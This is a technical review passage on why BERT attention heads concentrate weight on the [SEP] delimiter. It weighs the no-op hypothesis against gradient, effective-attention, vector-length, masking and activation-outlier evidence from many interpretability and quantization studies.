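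$$\Delta \mathcal{L} \approx \varepsilon\, g_i \cdot \big(f(x_k) - f(x_{\text{SEP}})\big)$$

This can be large even if $g_i \cdot f(x_{\text{SEP}})$ is zero. For example, using invented numbers and two-component vectors, suppose token $i$ attends to [SEP], a verb and an adverb, and $g_i = (-1, -0.5)$.

| Attended token | Weight | Transformed vector | Derivative for the weight | Derivative for the score |
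|---|---|---|---|---|
| [SEP] | 0.90 | (0.1, 0) | −0.1 | 0.072 |
| verb | 0.06 | (2, 1) | −2.5 | −0.139 |
| adverb | 0.04 | (−2, 1) | 1.5 | 0.067 |

In this example, attention to [SEP] matters 25 times less than attention to the verb by Clark and colleagues' measure. Changing the weight on [SEP] alone by 0.1 would change the loss by only 0.01. But moving 0.1 from [SEP] to the verb lowers the loss by about 0.24, and moving it to the adverb raises the loss by about 0.16. How much token $i$ attends to [SEP] therefore matters a good deal.

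The last column gives a fairer measure, because BERT's parameters control the scores and the softmax then determines the weights. Differentiating through the softmax gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_{ij}} = \alpha_{ij}\, g_i \cdot \big(f(x_j) - y_i\big)$$

Raising the score of [SEP] takes attention away from the verb and the adverb in proportion to their current weights. Measured this way, [SEP] matters slightly more than the adverb and about half as much as the verb.

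This doesn't count against the no-op hypothesis. If $f(x_{\text{SEP}})$ is close to zero, the head's output is

$$y_i \approx (1 - \alpha_{i,\text{SEP}})\, \bar{y}_i$$

where $\bar{y}_i$ is the output the head would produce if it divided all its attention among the other tokens in the same proportions. The weight on [SEP] then works like a volume control. At 0.9, everything else comes through at a tenth of its full strength, and at 0.05, almost at full strength. A head with a useful function needs to set this control correctly for each token. The gradient result supports the claim that [SEP] contributes little of its own, but it doesn't follow that attending more or less to [SEP] makes little difference to BERT's outputs.

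### Other limits of the gradient evidence

Clark and colleagues computed derivatives only of the masked-word loss, which is one of BERT's two training objectives. They left out the loss for next-sentence prediction, the task for which information about a whole segment should be most useful. If some heads used [SEP] to pass segment information towards [CLS] for that task, the derivatives could still be very small. The test also used pre-trained BERT, and fine-tuning could give the [SEP] vectors a new use.

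Averages can also hide exceptions. If a head's attention to [SEP] has a derivative of 1 for 2% of tokens and 0.01 for the rest, the mean is about 0.03, which looks negligible. Comparing layers is even harder because $g_i$ varies with depth, and in the last layer it is zero for every token that BERT doesn't have to predict. The comparison between [SEP] and other tokens within a layer is therefore more reliable than the drop from one layer to the next.

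The coincidence at layer 5 doesn't show which change came first during training. Heads may have learned to attend to [SEP] as a way to do nothing, because its transformed vector was already short. Or [SEP] may have attracted attention for some other reason, such as its presence in every input, and training then shortened its transformed vectors so that this attention did less harm. In both cases, the final model would have heavy attention to [SEP] and small derivatives.

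A derivative also describes only small changes around the current weights. Going from 0.9 to zero is a large change, and the layers that follow are not linear. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, reduced this problem by averaging the derivative over a whole path. They scaled all the attention weights in a layer from zero up to their normal values in 20 steps and computed

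$$\mathrm{Attr}_{ij} = \alpha_{ij} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(tA)}{\partial \alpha_{ij}}\, dt$$

where $A$ contains the layer's attention weights and $F$ is the model's output. In a BERT-base (cased) model fine-tuned on MNLI, they show one head in which the weights between [SEP] and other tokens are relatively large but receive little attribution. The example is a pair of contradictory sentences, and most of the attribution goes to the links between "don't" in one and "I know" in the other.

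Because the formula multiplies the average derivative along the path by the weight, a large weight with a small attribution must have had a very small average derivative, either because the derivative stayed small or because positive and negative values cancelled. This extends the gradient result beyond small changes and to a fine-tuned model, but only for one head and one input. The scaled weights sum to less than 1 along the path, so the method doesn't measure what happens when attention moves from [SEP] to other tokens.

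Another approach does not use the loss. Some changes to a row of attention weights leave the head's output unchanged because the changes in the weighted vectors cancel out. Such changes always exist when an input has more than 64 tokens, since each value vector has only 64 components. "Effective attention" is what remains of the weights after removing the part that does not affect the output. If $f(x_{\text{SEP}})$ were exactly zero, the effective attention to [SEP] would also be zero.

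*Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (2021) applies this to the attention from [CLS] in the final layer, for several tasks. Effective attention to [SEP] and punctuation is lower than ordinary attention, but the two are about the same for [CLS]. This agrees with the gradient evidence about [SEP] and suggests that the same may not hold for [CLS], at least in the final layer.

### Is attention to [SEP] needed to relate two sentences?

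Kovaleva and colleagues seem to take the opposite view, remarking as they introduce their five classes that attention to special tokens is "important for cross-sentence reasoning". They don't propose the no-op hypothesis, though later papers sometimes cite them in support of it. They also don't test their remark. They disable a head by making its attention weights uniform, which changes its attention to every token and so can't isolate the role of [SEP].

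Some of their results are evidence against the remark. They traced the vertical stripes to pre-training, and the two word-matching heads that their STS-B and RTE models relied on can relate the sentences without going through a delimiter.

Search models provide a more direct test, because they have to compare a query with a passage. Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026), in *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*, studied three such models, based on BERT-base, BERT-large and the smaller MiniLM. Each receives the input [CLS] query [SEP] passage [SEP] and predicts whether the passage is relevant. The researchers computed gradient attributions along a path, similar to those of Hao and colleagues. They also removed parts of the models and trained a filter that lets through only the information needed for the prediction. For the attributions, they treated [CLS],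 the query, the passage and each [SEP] as separate sources and destinations to see which parts exchanged information.

Query and passage tokens exchange information directly through most of the layers. Information about relevance then collects in the query tokens and reaches [CLS] in the last few layers, although the three models differ in how they build it up there. Vast and colleagues conclude that [SEP] is a no-op and that [CLS] may also be one in the early to middle layers. They cite Zhan and colleagues' earlier study of one of these models, which found that [CLS], [SEP] and punctuation attracted much of the attention in most layers but carried little information about relevance.

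This is the best evidence against the remark about cross-sentence reasoning, since the purpose of these models is to relate two texts. It also extends the no-op claim to fine-tuned models. But Vast and colleagues looked for information about relevance, so a [SEP] token that carried other information would still appear to do nothing. The suggestion about [CLS] doesn't conflict with the result for effective attention, which concerned the final layer.

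In 2020, Rogers and colleagues described the functions of special tokens as "not yet well understood". They contrasted the no-op idea with the heavy attention to [SEP] and [CLS] that Kovaleva and colleagues found after fine-tuning. But heavy attention by itself isn't evidence against a no-op, because even an idle head's attention must be distributed over some tokens.

### Blocking attention to delimiters

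One way to test the no-op hypothesis is to stop tokens from attending to [SEP] and see whether the model gets worse. The result is hard to interpret because masking a token sets its weight to zero before the softmax divides by the total, which increases all the other weights. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) makes this point about image models, where this rescaling alone can change the computation considerably if the masked token was heavily attended.

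In the example above, masking [SEP] multiplies the weights on the verb and the adverb by 10, to 0.6 and 0.4. The head's output changes from (0.13, 0.10) to (0.4, 1.0). If we instead delete the contribution of [SEP] and leave the other weights alone, the output becomes (0.04, 0.10), which is much closer to the original. The two interventions test different things:

| Intervention | If [SEP] is a no-op | If [SEP] carries a summary |
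|---|---|---|
| Mask [SEP], so that other weights grow | the model gets worse, because idle heads become active | the model gets worse |
| Delete the contribution of [SEP], with other weights unchanged | little changes | the model gets worse |

Only deleting the contribution separates the two explanations. But $f(x_{\text{SEP}})$ might be nearly the same in every text, and later layers could then depend on it as a constant. In that case, deleting it would hurt performance even though it carried no information about the text. Replacing the contribution with its average over many texts would avoid this problem.

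In the closest published experiment on BERT, Bai and colleagues masked attention to the tokens that commonly attract it, namely the special tokens, periods and the second token of the input. They fine-tuned BERT-base and RoBERTa-base on 3,000 MNLI examples with and without the mask, and also tested the models on SNLI, a different dataset for the same task. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

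| Model | MNLI, normal attention | MNLI, blocked | SNLI, normal attention | SNLI, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 69.2 | 61.8 | 59.4 | at most 50.9 |
| RoBERTa-base | 76.1 | 49.9 | 70.1 | at most 45.8 |

Guessing would give about 33% on MNLI, so RoBERTa lost more than half of its advantage over chance. Attending to these tokens clearly matters. Bai and colleagues suggest that common tokens can carry knowledge from one task to a similar one. They also note that, after fine-tuning, the vectors of these tokens can be close to the [CLS] vector, so they may hold information about the task. That would fit the aggregation explanation better than the no-op hypothesis.

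The losses could just as well have occurred because idle heads suddenly had to attend to words. The models had only 3,000 examples to adjust to a large change in nearly every layer. The experiment also blocked several kinds of token at once, so one can't attribute the drop to [SEP]. The experiment is good evidence against the idea that attention to these tokens is useless, but it doesn't show what the attention is for.

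Removing the tokens from the input is even less specific. Qiao, Xiong and colleagues (2019) did this in *Understanding the Behaviors of BERT in Ranking*, using a BERT-large model fine-tuned to rank passages for search queries. In a sample of 100 queries, [CLS] and [SEP] received the most attention, and removing them lowered the mean reciprocal rank by 15%. (This score is higher when a relevant passage appears nearer the top of the list.) Qiao and colleagues infer that BERT uses these tokens to tell the query from the passage. But the model normally computes its ranking score from the final [CLS] vector, so removing [CLS] could cause much of the loss.

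Qiao and colleagues also removed very common words such as "the". These had received as much attention as other words, but removing them had no effect on the ranking. They concluded that BERT "dumps redundant attention weights" on these words, which is close to the no-op idea but applies to ordinary words.

Models may also depend less on delimiters if they can learn without them. *Random-LTD* (2022) reduces the compute needed for training by letting randomly chosen tokens skip some layers. In BERT pre-training, keeping [CLS] and [SEP] in every layer, rather than letting them skip layers too, improved neither pre-training loss nor results after fine-tuning on MNLI and QQP. Perhaps the heads learned to use other tokens when a delimiter was missing. Trained models can also depend little on the tokens they attend to most. According to *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026),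 masking these tokens causes only minor losses in text-generating models that, like BERT, attend in both directions.

A more informative experiment would compare two runs of pre-trained BERT, one that masks [SEP] and one that replaces its contribution with an average, but nobody seems to have published this comparison. Measuring both masked-word loss and next-sentence accuracy would also show whether [SEP] carries information that the original gradient test could not detect.

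## Why large attention weights on [SEP] add little to the output

The gradient test did not show whether the transformed vectors of [SEP] are short or point in directions that don't matter for masked-word prediction. Kobayashi and colleagues (2020) measured their lengths and found that they tend to be short where [SEP] receives large attention weights.

### Weight times length

A head's output is the sum of the vectors $\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore measure a token's contribution by the length of this product instead of the weight alone:

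$$\|\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\| = \alpha_{ij}\,\|f(x_j)\|$$

In head 4 of layer 2 of pre-trained BERT-base (uncased), the transformed vectors have lengths from 0.96 to 12.66. Suppose a token gives 0.8 of its attention to the token with the shortest vector and 0.1 to the one with the longest. Their contributions are

$$0.8 \times 0.96 \approx 0.77 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.1 \times 12.66 \approx 1.27$$

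The attention map would show eight times as much weight on the first token as on the second, yet the second contributes about 65% more to the output. Of all 144 heads, this one has the greatest spread in vector lengths relative to their mean. In an average head, the standard deviation of the lengths is 22% of the mean.

Kobayashi and colleagues reused 992 of the Wikipedia sequences from Clark and colleagues. The attention weights again peaked at [CLS], [SEP] and punctuation. When the researchers multiplied the weights by the vector lengths, the contributions of these tokens were generally small.

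The rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69 for [SEP], −0.34 for [CLS], −0.25 for periods and commas, and −0.06 for all other tokens. Large weights on [SEP] thus tend to go with short vectors, while weight and length are almost unrelated for ordinary words.

Within one head and one input, $f(x_{\text{SEP}})$ is the same for every token that attends to that [SEP], so the −0.69 correlation must come from differences between heads, layers, inputs and the two [SEP] tokens. Most heads have either a high average weight on [SEP] and a short average vector, or a low average weight and a long average vector.

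A rank correlation also does not measure how much shorter the vectors get, so the direct measurement of the contributions is better evidence. If the weight rose from 0.1 to 0.8 while the length fell only from 4 to 3, the correlation would be perfectly negative, but the contribution would grow from 0.4 to 2.4.

The [SEP] vectors must be much shorter than average to offset their large attention weights in the middle layers. If a head gives 60% of its attention to the two [SEP] tokens and their vectors are half as long as those of the other tokens, they still supply 43% of the summed lengths of the weighted vectors. They supply 27% if their vectors are a quarter as long, and 13% if they are a tenth as long.

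### Common words have short vectors too

The input vectors $x$ vary less in length than the transformed vectors, and the standard deviation of the input lengths is only 12% of their mean. Most of the variation in the transformed vectors' lengths therefore comes from the transformation $f$, which stretches vectors more in some directions than in others. [SEP] presumably has a short transformed vector because its input vector points in a direction that the head's value and output matrices shrink.

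Frequent tokens in general, not just delimiters, tend to have short vectors. Kobayashi and colleagues ranked words from most to least frequent and found that rank had a correlation of 0.75 with vector length, averaged over all heads. The correlation was still 0.69 when they left out special tokens, periods and commas. In BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000 entries, the period ranks second in frequency, the comma third, [SEP] 28th and [CLS] 50th, so all four are among the tokens with short vectors.

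The short [SEP] vector therefore looks like part of a general tendency to reduce the contribution of common tokens. A short vector alone isn't enough for a token to receive a large attention weight, since the correlation between frequency rank and attention weight was only 0.06. A head could in principle add little to its output by attending to "the", but [SEP] has the advantage of being in every input.

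### How the lengths support the no-op reading

The no-op hypothesis requires a token that can receive most of a head's attention and still add very little to the head's output. The length measurements show that [SEP] is often such a token. Bondarenko and colleagues later reported the same combination of large weights and small values in their work on quantization.

However, the summed lengths can understate [SEP]'s share of the output, because contributions from different words partly cancel. Suppose [SEP] has a weight of 0.6 and a vector of length 0.1, while 100 words each have a weight of 0.004 and a vector of length 1, in unrelated directions. The weighted lengths sum to 0.06 for [SEP] and 0.4 for the words. But the words' weighted vectors add up to a vector only about 0.04 long, so [SEP] contributes more than all the words together. The no-op reading still holds, because it depends on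 the size of the update, whichever tokens supply it, and the whole output is only about 0.07 long, compared with 1 for a head that attends fully to one word.

In a follow-up study, Kobayashi and colleagues (2021) measured how much vector lengths matter in the layer as a whole. Taking the lengths into account lowers the share of the output that comes from other tokens from 97.1% to 85.2%. Adding the residual connection lowers it to 22.3%, and layer normalization lowers it to 18.8%. The residual connection has a far larger effect than the short vectors, although heavy attention to short vectors is one reason the attention output is small compared with the residual.

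The same study offers indirect evidence that BERT updates a token more when the token needs information from its context. In the middle and deep layers, [MASK] tokens take 19–30% from other tokens, compared with 15–20% for tokens overall. A masked position needs that information, while most other tokens already contain the word BERT has to predict. The difference is consistent with heads often adding little to ordinary tokens, but it doesn't show that attention to [SEP] is the cause.

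Kobayashi and colleagues (2020) tested the method on translation. They trained German-to-English models, used attention to guess which German word corresponds to each English one, and compared the guesses with human alignments. In the best layer, using contributions, which take vector length into account, instead of weights alone reduced the alignment error rate from 29.8% to 25.0%. This was partly because the end-of-sentence token often received heavy attention but had a short vector.

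### Effective attention

Effective attention provides a second check on the attention weights. *On Identifiability in Transformers* introduced it, and the calculation for one head works as follows:

1. Stack the value vectors of the $n$ tokens into a table $V$ with $n$ rows and 64 columns.
2. Find every set of weight changes $u$ for which $uV = 0$. These changes cancel out in the output. They form a space, called the left null space, with at least $n - 64$ dimensions.
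3. For each row of the attention map $A$, compute the part that lies in this space, $P(A)$.
4. Subtract it to get the effective attention $A^{\perp} = A - P(A)$.

Replacing the ordinary attention weights $A$ with the effective weights $A^{\perp}$ leaves the output unchanged, because $A^{\perp}V = AV$. For a 122-token input, at least 58 of the 122 dimensions have no effect on the output. For inputs of up to 64 tokens, there is normally nothing to subtract, so effective and ordinary attention are identical. Effective weights can be negative and need not sum to 1, so a softmax could not produce them.

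Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, confirmed the threshold of 64 in a one-layer model trained on film reviews. But they disputed the claim that infinitely many attention maps could have produced the same output. A head computes its scores from queries and keys of limited length, so it may be unable to generate the alternative maps. The subtraction still leaves the output unchanged, whether or not the head could have produced the new weights.

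On the Wikipedia data, the subtraction removed the peak for [SEP] in the middle layers and the sharp peak for punctuation in layers 10 to 12. *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* extended the comparison to BERT-base models fine-tuned on five GLUE tasks, using the classifier from Kovaleva and colleagues to label the attention maps. The table gives the estimated percentages of vertical and block maps.

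| Task | Vertical, ordinary | Vertical, effective | Block, ordinary | Block, effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 27.9 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 32.6 |
| MRPC | 31.8 | 13.0 | 3.4 | 25.5 |
| QNLI | 27.9 | 5.1 | 4.7 | 29.3 |
| SST-2 | 17.6 | 14.6 | 38.5 | 33.8 |
| STS-B | 35.5 | 13.6 | 4.0 | 36.0 |

The fall in vertical maps is consistent with the loss of attention to [SEP], but the exact percentages may be unreliable. The ordinary results for RTE and QNLI are identical in four of the five classes and differ by only 0.2 points in the fifth, possibly because of a copying error. The classifier labels 38.5% of SST-2 maps as block maps even though each input contains only one sentence, so it probably mislabels many of them.

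SST-2 inputs also average only 25 tokens, and at that length effective attention should equal ordinary attention. The difference probably comes from padding, the filler tokens that bring inputs to a common length. They receive no attention but still have value vectors, and including these in $V$ creates a null space that the text itself doesn't have. If so, some of the changes on the other tasks may also come from padding. The Wikipedia result is more reliable because those sequences average 122 tokens.

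### [SEP] and [CLS] are not interchangeable

The two methods give similar results for [SEP] but seem to differ on [CLS]. Measured by vector length, both tokens contribute little. Under effective attention, [SEP] loses weight but [CLS] keeps most of it. *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* found this contrast in the final layer's attention from [CLS] and also in the attention from the other tokens across all layers and heads.

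A small example shows how both results can be right. Imagine a head with value vectors of only two components. A delimiter gets a weight of 0.8, and two words with the vectors (3, 0) and (4, 0) get 0.1 each. Together the words contribute a vector of length 0.7. The effective weight of the delimiter depends on its own vector:

| Delimiter's vector | Length of its contribution | Its effective weight |
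|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| (0, 0.1) | 0.08 | 0.80 |

When the delimiter's vector is (1, 0), it supplies more than half of the output but has almost no effective weight. The words' vectors point in the same direction and are longer, so smaller weights on them can produce the same result. When the delimiter's vector is (0, 0.1), it contributes little but keeps its full weight, because no other token can replace it. Effective attention measures whether other tokens could replace a contribution, so a low value does not prove that the contribution was small.

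A short [CLS] vector in a distinctive direction would explain both findings. The findings could also differ because Kobayashi and colleagues used pre-trained BERT, while *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* used fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning for classification relies on [CLS], so it could lengthen the [CLS] vectors. The effective attention paper links [SEP] to pre-training and [CLS] only to fine-tuning, but this can't be the full explanation because BERT already uses [CLS] for next-sentence prediction during pre-training.

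The gradients, vector lengths and effective attention for [SEP] all fit the no-op hypothesis. The evidence is weaker for [CLS], because its attention weights and vector lengths offset each other less consistently and its effective attention remains high. Studies that group the two as "special tokens" can therefore make evidence about [SEP] seem to apply to [CLS] as well. A vertical stripe on [CLS], which is most common in the early layers, could come from an idle head or from a head that passes on a small but distinctive signal.

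### Tracing the patterns back to the input

Attention maps compare positions within one layer, but the vectors at those positions already mix information from several words. According to a gradient measure in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, a token's own input accounts for a median of 30.6% of its vector after the first layer and 10.7% after the last. Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Telling BERT's Full Story*, extended this measure to individual heads. They computed how strongly a head's output responds to small changes in each of the original input tokens:

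$$C_{ij} = \frac{\|\partial y_i / \partial x_j^{(0)}\|}{\sum_k \|\partial y_i / \partial x_k^{(0)}\|}$$

Here $x_j^{(0)}$ is the vector of token $j$ before the first layer. The experiments used pre-trained BERT-base (uncased) and 1,800 MNLI examples, each at most 64 tokens long so that effective and ordinary attention would be the same.

After four layers, the correlation between attention maps and input contributions was below 0.5 for most heads, and in the last four layers the median was below 0.25. In the example maps, vertical and diagonal patterns faded when the researchers traced them back to the input. The traced maps looked more like the heterogeneous type, with nearby tokens usually contributing most. Block patterns remained visible up to layer 4, which suggests that early layers gather context mainly within each sentence and later layers more widely.

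Pascual and colleagues conclude that [SEP] stores general context and that heads with vertical maps retrieve it. This conflicts with the no-op reading, but their measure can't establish how much a head retrieves. The contributions always sum to 1, so even a head with almost no output gets a complete map. The measure also doesn't account for the length of $f(x_j)$. The derivative with respect to the head's direct inputs is mainly $\alpha_{ij}$ times a matrix that is the same for every token, which largely explains why such derivatives closely matched the attention weights in most heads.

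Kobayashi and colleagues make the same objection to gradients taken with respect to input vectors. The objection doesn't apply to the test by Clark and colleagues, because they differentiated with respect to the attention weight, and that gradient depends on $f(x_j)$. The [SEP] vector may well contain context, but the short transformed vectors suggest that little of it reaches the heads' output.

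Delimiters may also explain another result of Pascual and colleagues, who found that early layers attend more to preceding tokens and later layers more to following ones. They suggested that BERT processes language from left to right. But every input starts with [CLS] and ends with [SEP], so a shift in attention from [CLS] to [SEP] with depth would produce the same trend even if BERT didn't process language in that order. German and Arabic versions of BERT showed the trend too, but this doesn't help decide between the explanations if their delimiters have the same positions. Repeating the measurement without the delimiters would help decide between them.

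### When a short vector still matters

The length of a contribution measures how far it moves a token's vector, but later layers may be much more sensitive to some directions than to others. BERT-base's input vectors have an average length of about 20, so adding the contribution of 0.77 from the first example would turn such a vector by at most 2.2 degrees. But if a token's score in a later head rose by 5 for each unit of movement in the contribution's direction, the contribution would raise that score by about 3.8. The token's attention weight would then grow more than 40-fold relative to tokens that had not received the contribution.

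*On Identifiability in Transformers* gives evidence that a vector's direction carries information in BERT. After a learned linear transformation, comparing vectors by angle identified 93% of the original input tokens from the last layer, while comparing them by distance worked less well. This is a reason not to assume that short vectors are unused, though it doesn't show that the small contributions from [SEP] matter.

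Small contributions can also add up across heads. If all 12 heads of a layer added 0.77 in the same direction, the total would be about 9.2, nearly half the length of the token's vector. The 18.8% average from Kobayashi and colleagues (2021) reduces this concern because they combined the heads before measuring, but individual cases could still be much higher than the average.

The vertical heads that survived pruning in Prasanna and colleagues' experiments may be exceptions that transmit something useful through delimiters, or they may matter only for the tokens that attend elsewhere. The small gradients are evidence against strong sensitivity to the [SEP] contribution, but only on average and only for masked-word prediction.

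## How softmax and activation outliers produce delimiter attention

A head can leave a token almost unchanged by directing nearly all of the token's attention to a [SEP] with a short transformed vector. Softmax makes attention this concentrated hard to produce. Researchers at Qualcomm have argued that BERT produces it with activation outliers, which are extremely large internal values at the positions of [SEP], periods and commas. They found these outliers while trying to run BERT with low-precision numbers, and later retrained the model with modified attention to test the explanation.

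### The score gap a no-op requires

Suppose an input has $n$ tokens, one of them [SEP], and all the other tokens have equal scores. For [SEP] to receive a share $p$ of the attention, its score must exceed the others by

$$g = \ln\left((n-1)\,\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

For 99% of the attention in a 128-token input, this is $\ln(127 \times 99) \approx 9.4$.

| Share on [SEP] | Gap with 128 tokens | Gap with 512 tokens |
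|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.8 | 6.2 |
| 90% | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| 99% | 9.4 | 10.8 |
| 99.9% | 11.8 | 13.1 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite |

The score gap must grow by about 2.3 for each tenfold cut in the attention that goes to other tokens. The head divides its dot products by 8 to get the scores, so a gap of 9.4 means a difference of about 75 between the dot products.

A head that is only sometimes idle needs an even wider range of scores. If [SEP] scores 9.4, a relevant word must score about 12.4 to receive 95% of the attention.

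### How 8-bit quantization exposed the outliers

Neural networks normally compute with 16-bit or 32-bit numbers. Quantization replaces these with integers of fewer bits, which saves memory and energy. With 8 bits, only 256 different values are available. Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2021), in *Understanding and Overcoming the Challenges of Efficient Transformer Quantization*, used evenly spaced values:

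$$\hat{x} = s\,\Big(\mathrm{clip}\big(\mathrm{round}(x/s) + z,\; 0,\; 255\big) - z\Big)$$

Here $s$ is the step between neighbouring values and $z$ is the integer that stands for zero. In the standard method, all values in an activation tensor share the same $s$ and $z$.

This scheme works poorly when there is an outlier. If most activations lie between −2 and 2 but one is 100, covering the whole range requires steps of 0.4, which leaves about ten values for the other activations. Limiting the range to between −2 and 2 keeps the ordinary activations precise but reduces the outlier to 2.

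Bondarenko and colleagues quantized BERT-base (uncased) after fine-tuning it on eight GLUE tasks.

| Numbers in 8 bits | GLUE average | MNLI | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.06 | 84.91 | 91.58 |
| Learned parameters | 83.23 | 84.58 | 91.43 |
| Activations | 70.25 | 52.80 | 52.44 |
| Both | 71.03 | 50.31 | 52.32 |

The activations caused almost all of the damage. QNLI has two classes, so the quantized model was barely better than guessing there.

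To locate the problem, the researchers left one kind of activation unquantized at a time, using a cruder rule for setting the quantization ranges. MNLI accuracy was 42.67% with every activation quantized. It was 42.54% with the attention scores unquantized and 50.35% with the attention weights unquantized, but 82.56% with the sum of the feed-forward network's output and the residual connection unquantized. Leaving that sum unquantized only in layers 10 and 11 gave 81.24%.

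In layer 11, the feed-forward output contained values more than six standard deviations from the mean. These outliers appeared in the same few components for many inputs and tended to occur at [SEP]. One proposed remedy uses this regularity by sorting the 768 components by range and splitting them into groups, each with its own step size. With three groups, sorting raised QNLI accuracy from 80.74% to 91.07% because it put the outlier components together, where they did not affect the other groups. With six sorted groups, the GLUE average recovered to 82.45.

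The mismatch in ranges also appeared in BERT-large, RoBERTa and two smaller relatives of BERT, so it isn't a quirk of one trained model.

### From an outlier to attention on [SEP]

Bondarenko and colleagues (2023) recorded the outliers in layers 10 and 11 of a BERT-base model fine-tuned on MNLI. More than 97% of them were at [SEP], periods and commas. They occurred in only seven of the 768 hidden dimensions, mostly 180 and 720. Head 3 gave nearly all its attention to these same tokens, whose value vectors were small. For some inputs, it also attended to other words and so updated only some of the tokens.

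The proposed chain runs from one layer into the next:

1. A feed-forward network produces very large values in a few components of the delimiters' vectors.
2. Layer normalization rescales these vectors, but the outliers still stand out.
3. In the next layer, the outliers give the delimiters large key components. Most tokens' queries match these, so the delimiters get high scores.
4. Softmax turns the high scores into nearly all of the attention.
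5. The delimiters' value vectors are small, so the head adds almost nothing.

A single outlier component could be enough to produce delimiter attention. Suppose the component equals 25 in the normalized vector of [SEP] and 0 in the vectors of all other tokens. A key matrix entry of 0.4 turns the 25 into a key component of 10. If the matching query component is 7.6 for every token, the dot product is 76 and the scaled score is 9.5, which gives [SEP] about 99% of the attention in a 128-token input.

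Bondarenko and colleagues attribute the outliers' size to layer normalization, which divides a vector by its standard deviation. A large outlier increases that standard deviation. The table assumes the other 767 components have a standard deviation of 1 and omits the learned scale and shift.

| Outlier before normalization | After normalization |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9.4 |
| 50 | 24.2 |
| 100 | 26.7 |
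| 700 | 27.7 |

Producing a large value after layer normalization requires a much larger value before it. But normalization limits each component to at most $\sqrt{767} \approx 27.7$ before learned scaling, so increasing an input from 100 to 700 barely changes the output. The need for high attention scores therefore better explains why outliers exist than why they reach the hundreds.

Bondarenko and colleagues also expect outliers to grow for as long as training continues, because softmax never outputs exact zeros and so some gradient always favours a wider gap. But this gradient weakens quickly as the gap grows. If the loss falls in proportion to the leaked attention, which shrinks like $e^{-g}$, plain gradient descent adds only about 0.7 to the gap each time the training length doubles. Adam, the type of optimizer used for BERT, rescales small gradients and could speed up the growth.

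Head 3 attends to delimiters in the maps, but its match with component 180 does not establish that an outlier there is the cause. The match comes from assigning 64 consecutive components to each head. In BERT, every head computes its queries, keys and values from all 768 components, so an outlier in component 180 can affect any head. The 2021 paper has more direct evidence for one head, head 6 of layer 11. On one MNLI input, a few query and key components accounted for the high scores of [SEP], much like the "[SEP]-matching neurons" that Vig had described.

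The other weak step in the argument is the inference from a large score gap to a large activation. If all 64 components of the queries are about 1.1 in size and those of the [SEP] key match them in sign and size, the score is about 9.5. A head can therefore put 99% of its attention on [SEP] without any outliers. Softmax makes a wide gap necessary, but BERT's use of a few very large components to produce it is a result of training and has to be established by experiment.

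### Disabling the outlier dimensions

Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, looked for outliers in parameters instead of activations, using the learned scale and shift of the layer normalization that ends each layer. They counted a component as an outlier dimension if its scale and shift were both at least three standard deviations from the mean in at least half of the layers. BERT-base (uncased) has two such dimensions, 308 and 381, counted from 0. Both are among the seven components that Bondarenko and colleagues list, but components 180 and 720, where most of the activation outliers occurred, are not outlier dimensions by this definition.

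Disabling the two dimensions means setting 48 of BERT's 110 million parameters to zero. This raised the masked-word loss from 2.30 to 4.53 and perplexity from about 10 to 93, while disabling two random dimensions gave a loss of 2.31. Disabling the original two dimensions in a model already fine-tuned on MNLI lowered its accuracy by 27.9 percentage points. Disabling them before fine-tuning lowered the final accuracy by only 1.4 points, so fine-tuning can largely compensate for their loss.

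Kovaleva and colleagues (2021) found that disabling the outlier dimensions in the last layer alone did little harm, but the loss grew as they included more of the earlier layers. One would expect this if the outliers work through attention in later layers, since no layers follow the last one. But the result would be the same if later layers used the outliers in some other way.

In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (2022), Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues disabled outlier dimensions 308 and 381 in pre-trained BERT-base and plotted the attention maps of all 12 heads in layer 10 for one MNLI sentence pair. The vertical stripes disappeared. This is the most direct evidence that outliers produce vertical attention, because the researchers changed only the outliers.

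To go beyond this single example, Puccetti and colleagues used 1,500 sequences from Wikipedia articles to correlate the size of the two components in each token's vector with the average attention the token received. On average, the correlation was clearly higher than for random components, where it was about 0, but it was sometimes negative in the first and last layers.

The loss of the stripes may also explain the loss of accuracy. Without a delimiter to attend to, idle heads would add the content of ordinary words to every token, as they would if one masked [SEP]. Puccetti and colleagues similarly suggest that the model can no longer focus on special tokens. But zeroing a component also removes whatever else it encodes. BERT without its outlier dimensions predicted common words too often and rare ones too seldom, so the components may carry information about word frequency that is unrelated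 to idle heads.

### Word frequency as a rival cause

Puccetti and colleagues think the uneven frequency of tokens in the training data causes the outliers. In BERT-base, the size of the outlier components correlates with how often a token occurs, even excluding [CLS] and [SEP]. To test for a causal link, they trained three BERT-medium models from the same starting point on differently prepared text. The first text had a [SEP] after every sentence. The second had one per 256 tokens, roughly a tenth as many. The third again had a [SEP] after every sentence, but with many occurrences of common tokens replaced by rare ones at random.

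| Training text | MNLI accuracy | Without the most damaging outlier |
|---|---|---|
| [SEP] after each sentence | 79.6 | 66.9 |
| One [SEP] per 256 tokens | 79.2 | 47.4 |
| Common tokens partly replaced | 76.8 | 74.4 |

Making common tokens rarer nearly removed the damage, which supports the frequency explanation. However, the replacement also garbled the text and made the model worse overall, which Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge could account for part of the effect. The result for [SEP] is harder to reconcile with their view. With a tenth as many [SEP] tokens, the damage from the worst outlier rose from 12.7 to 31.8 points. They suggest that this model relied more on its outlier because it had only one.

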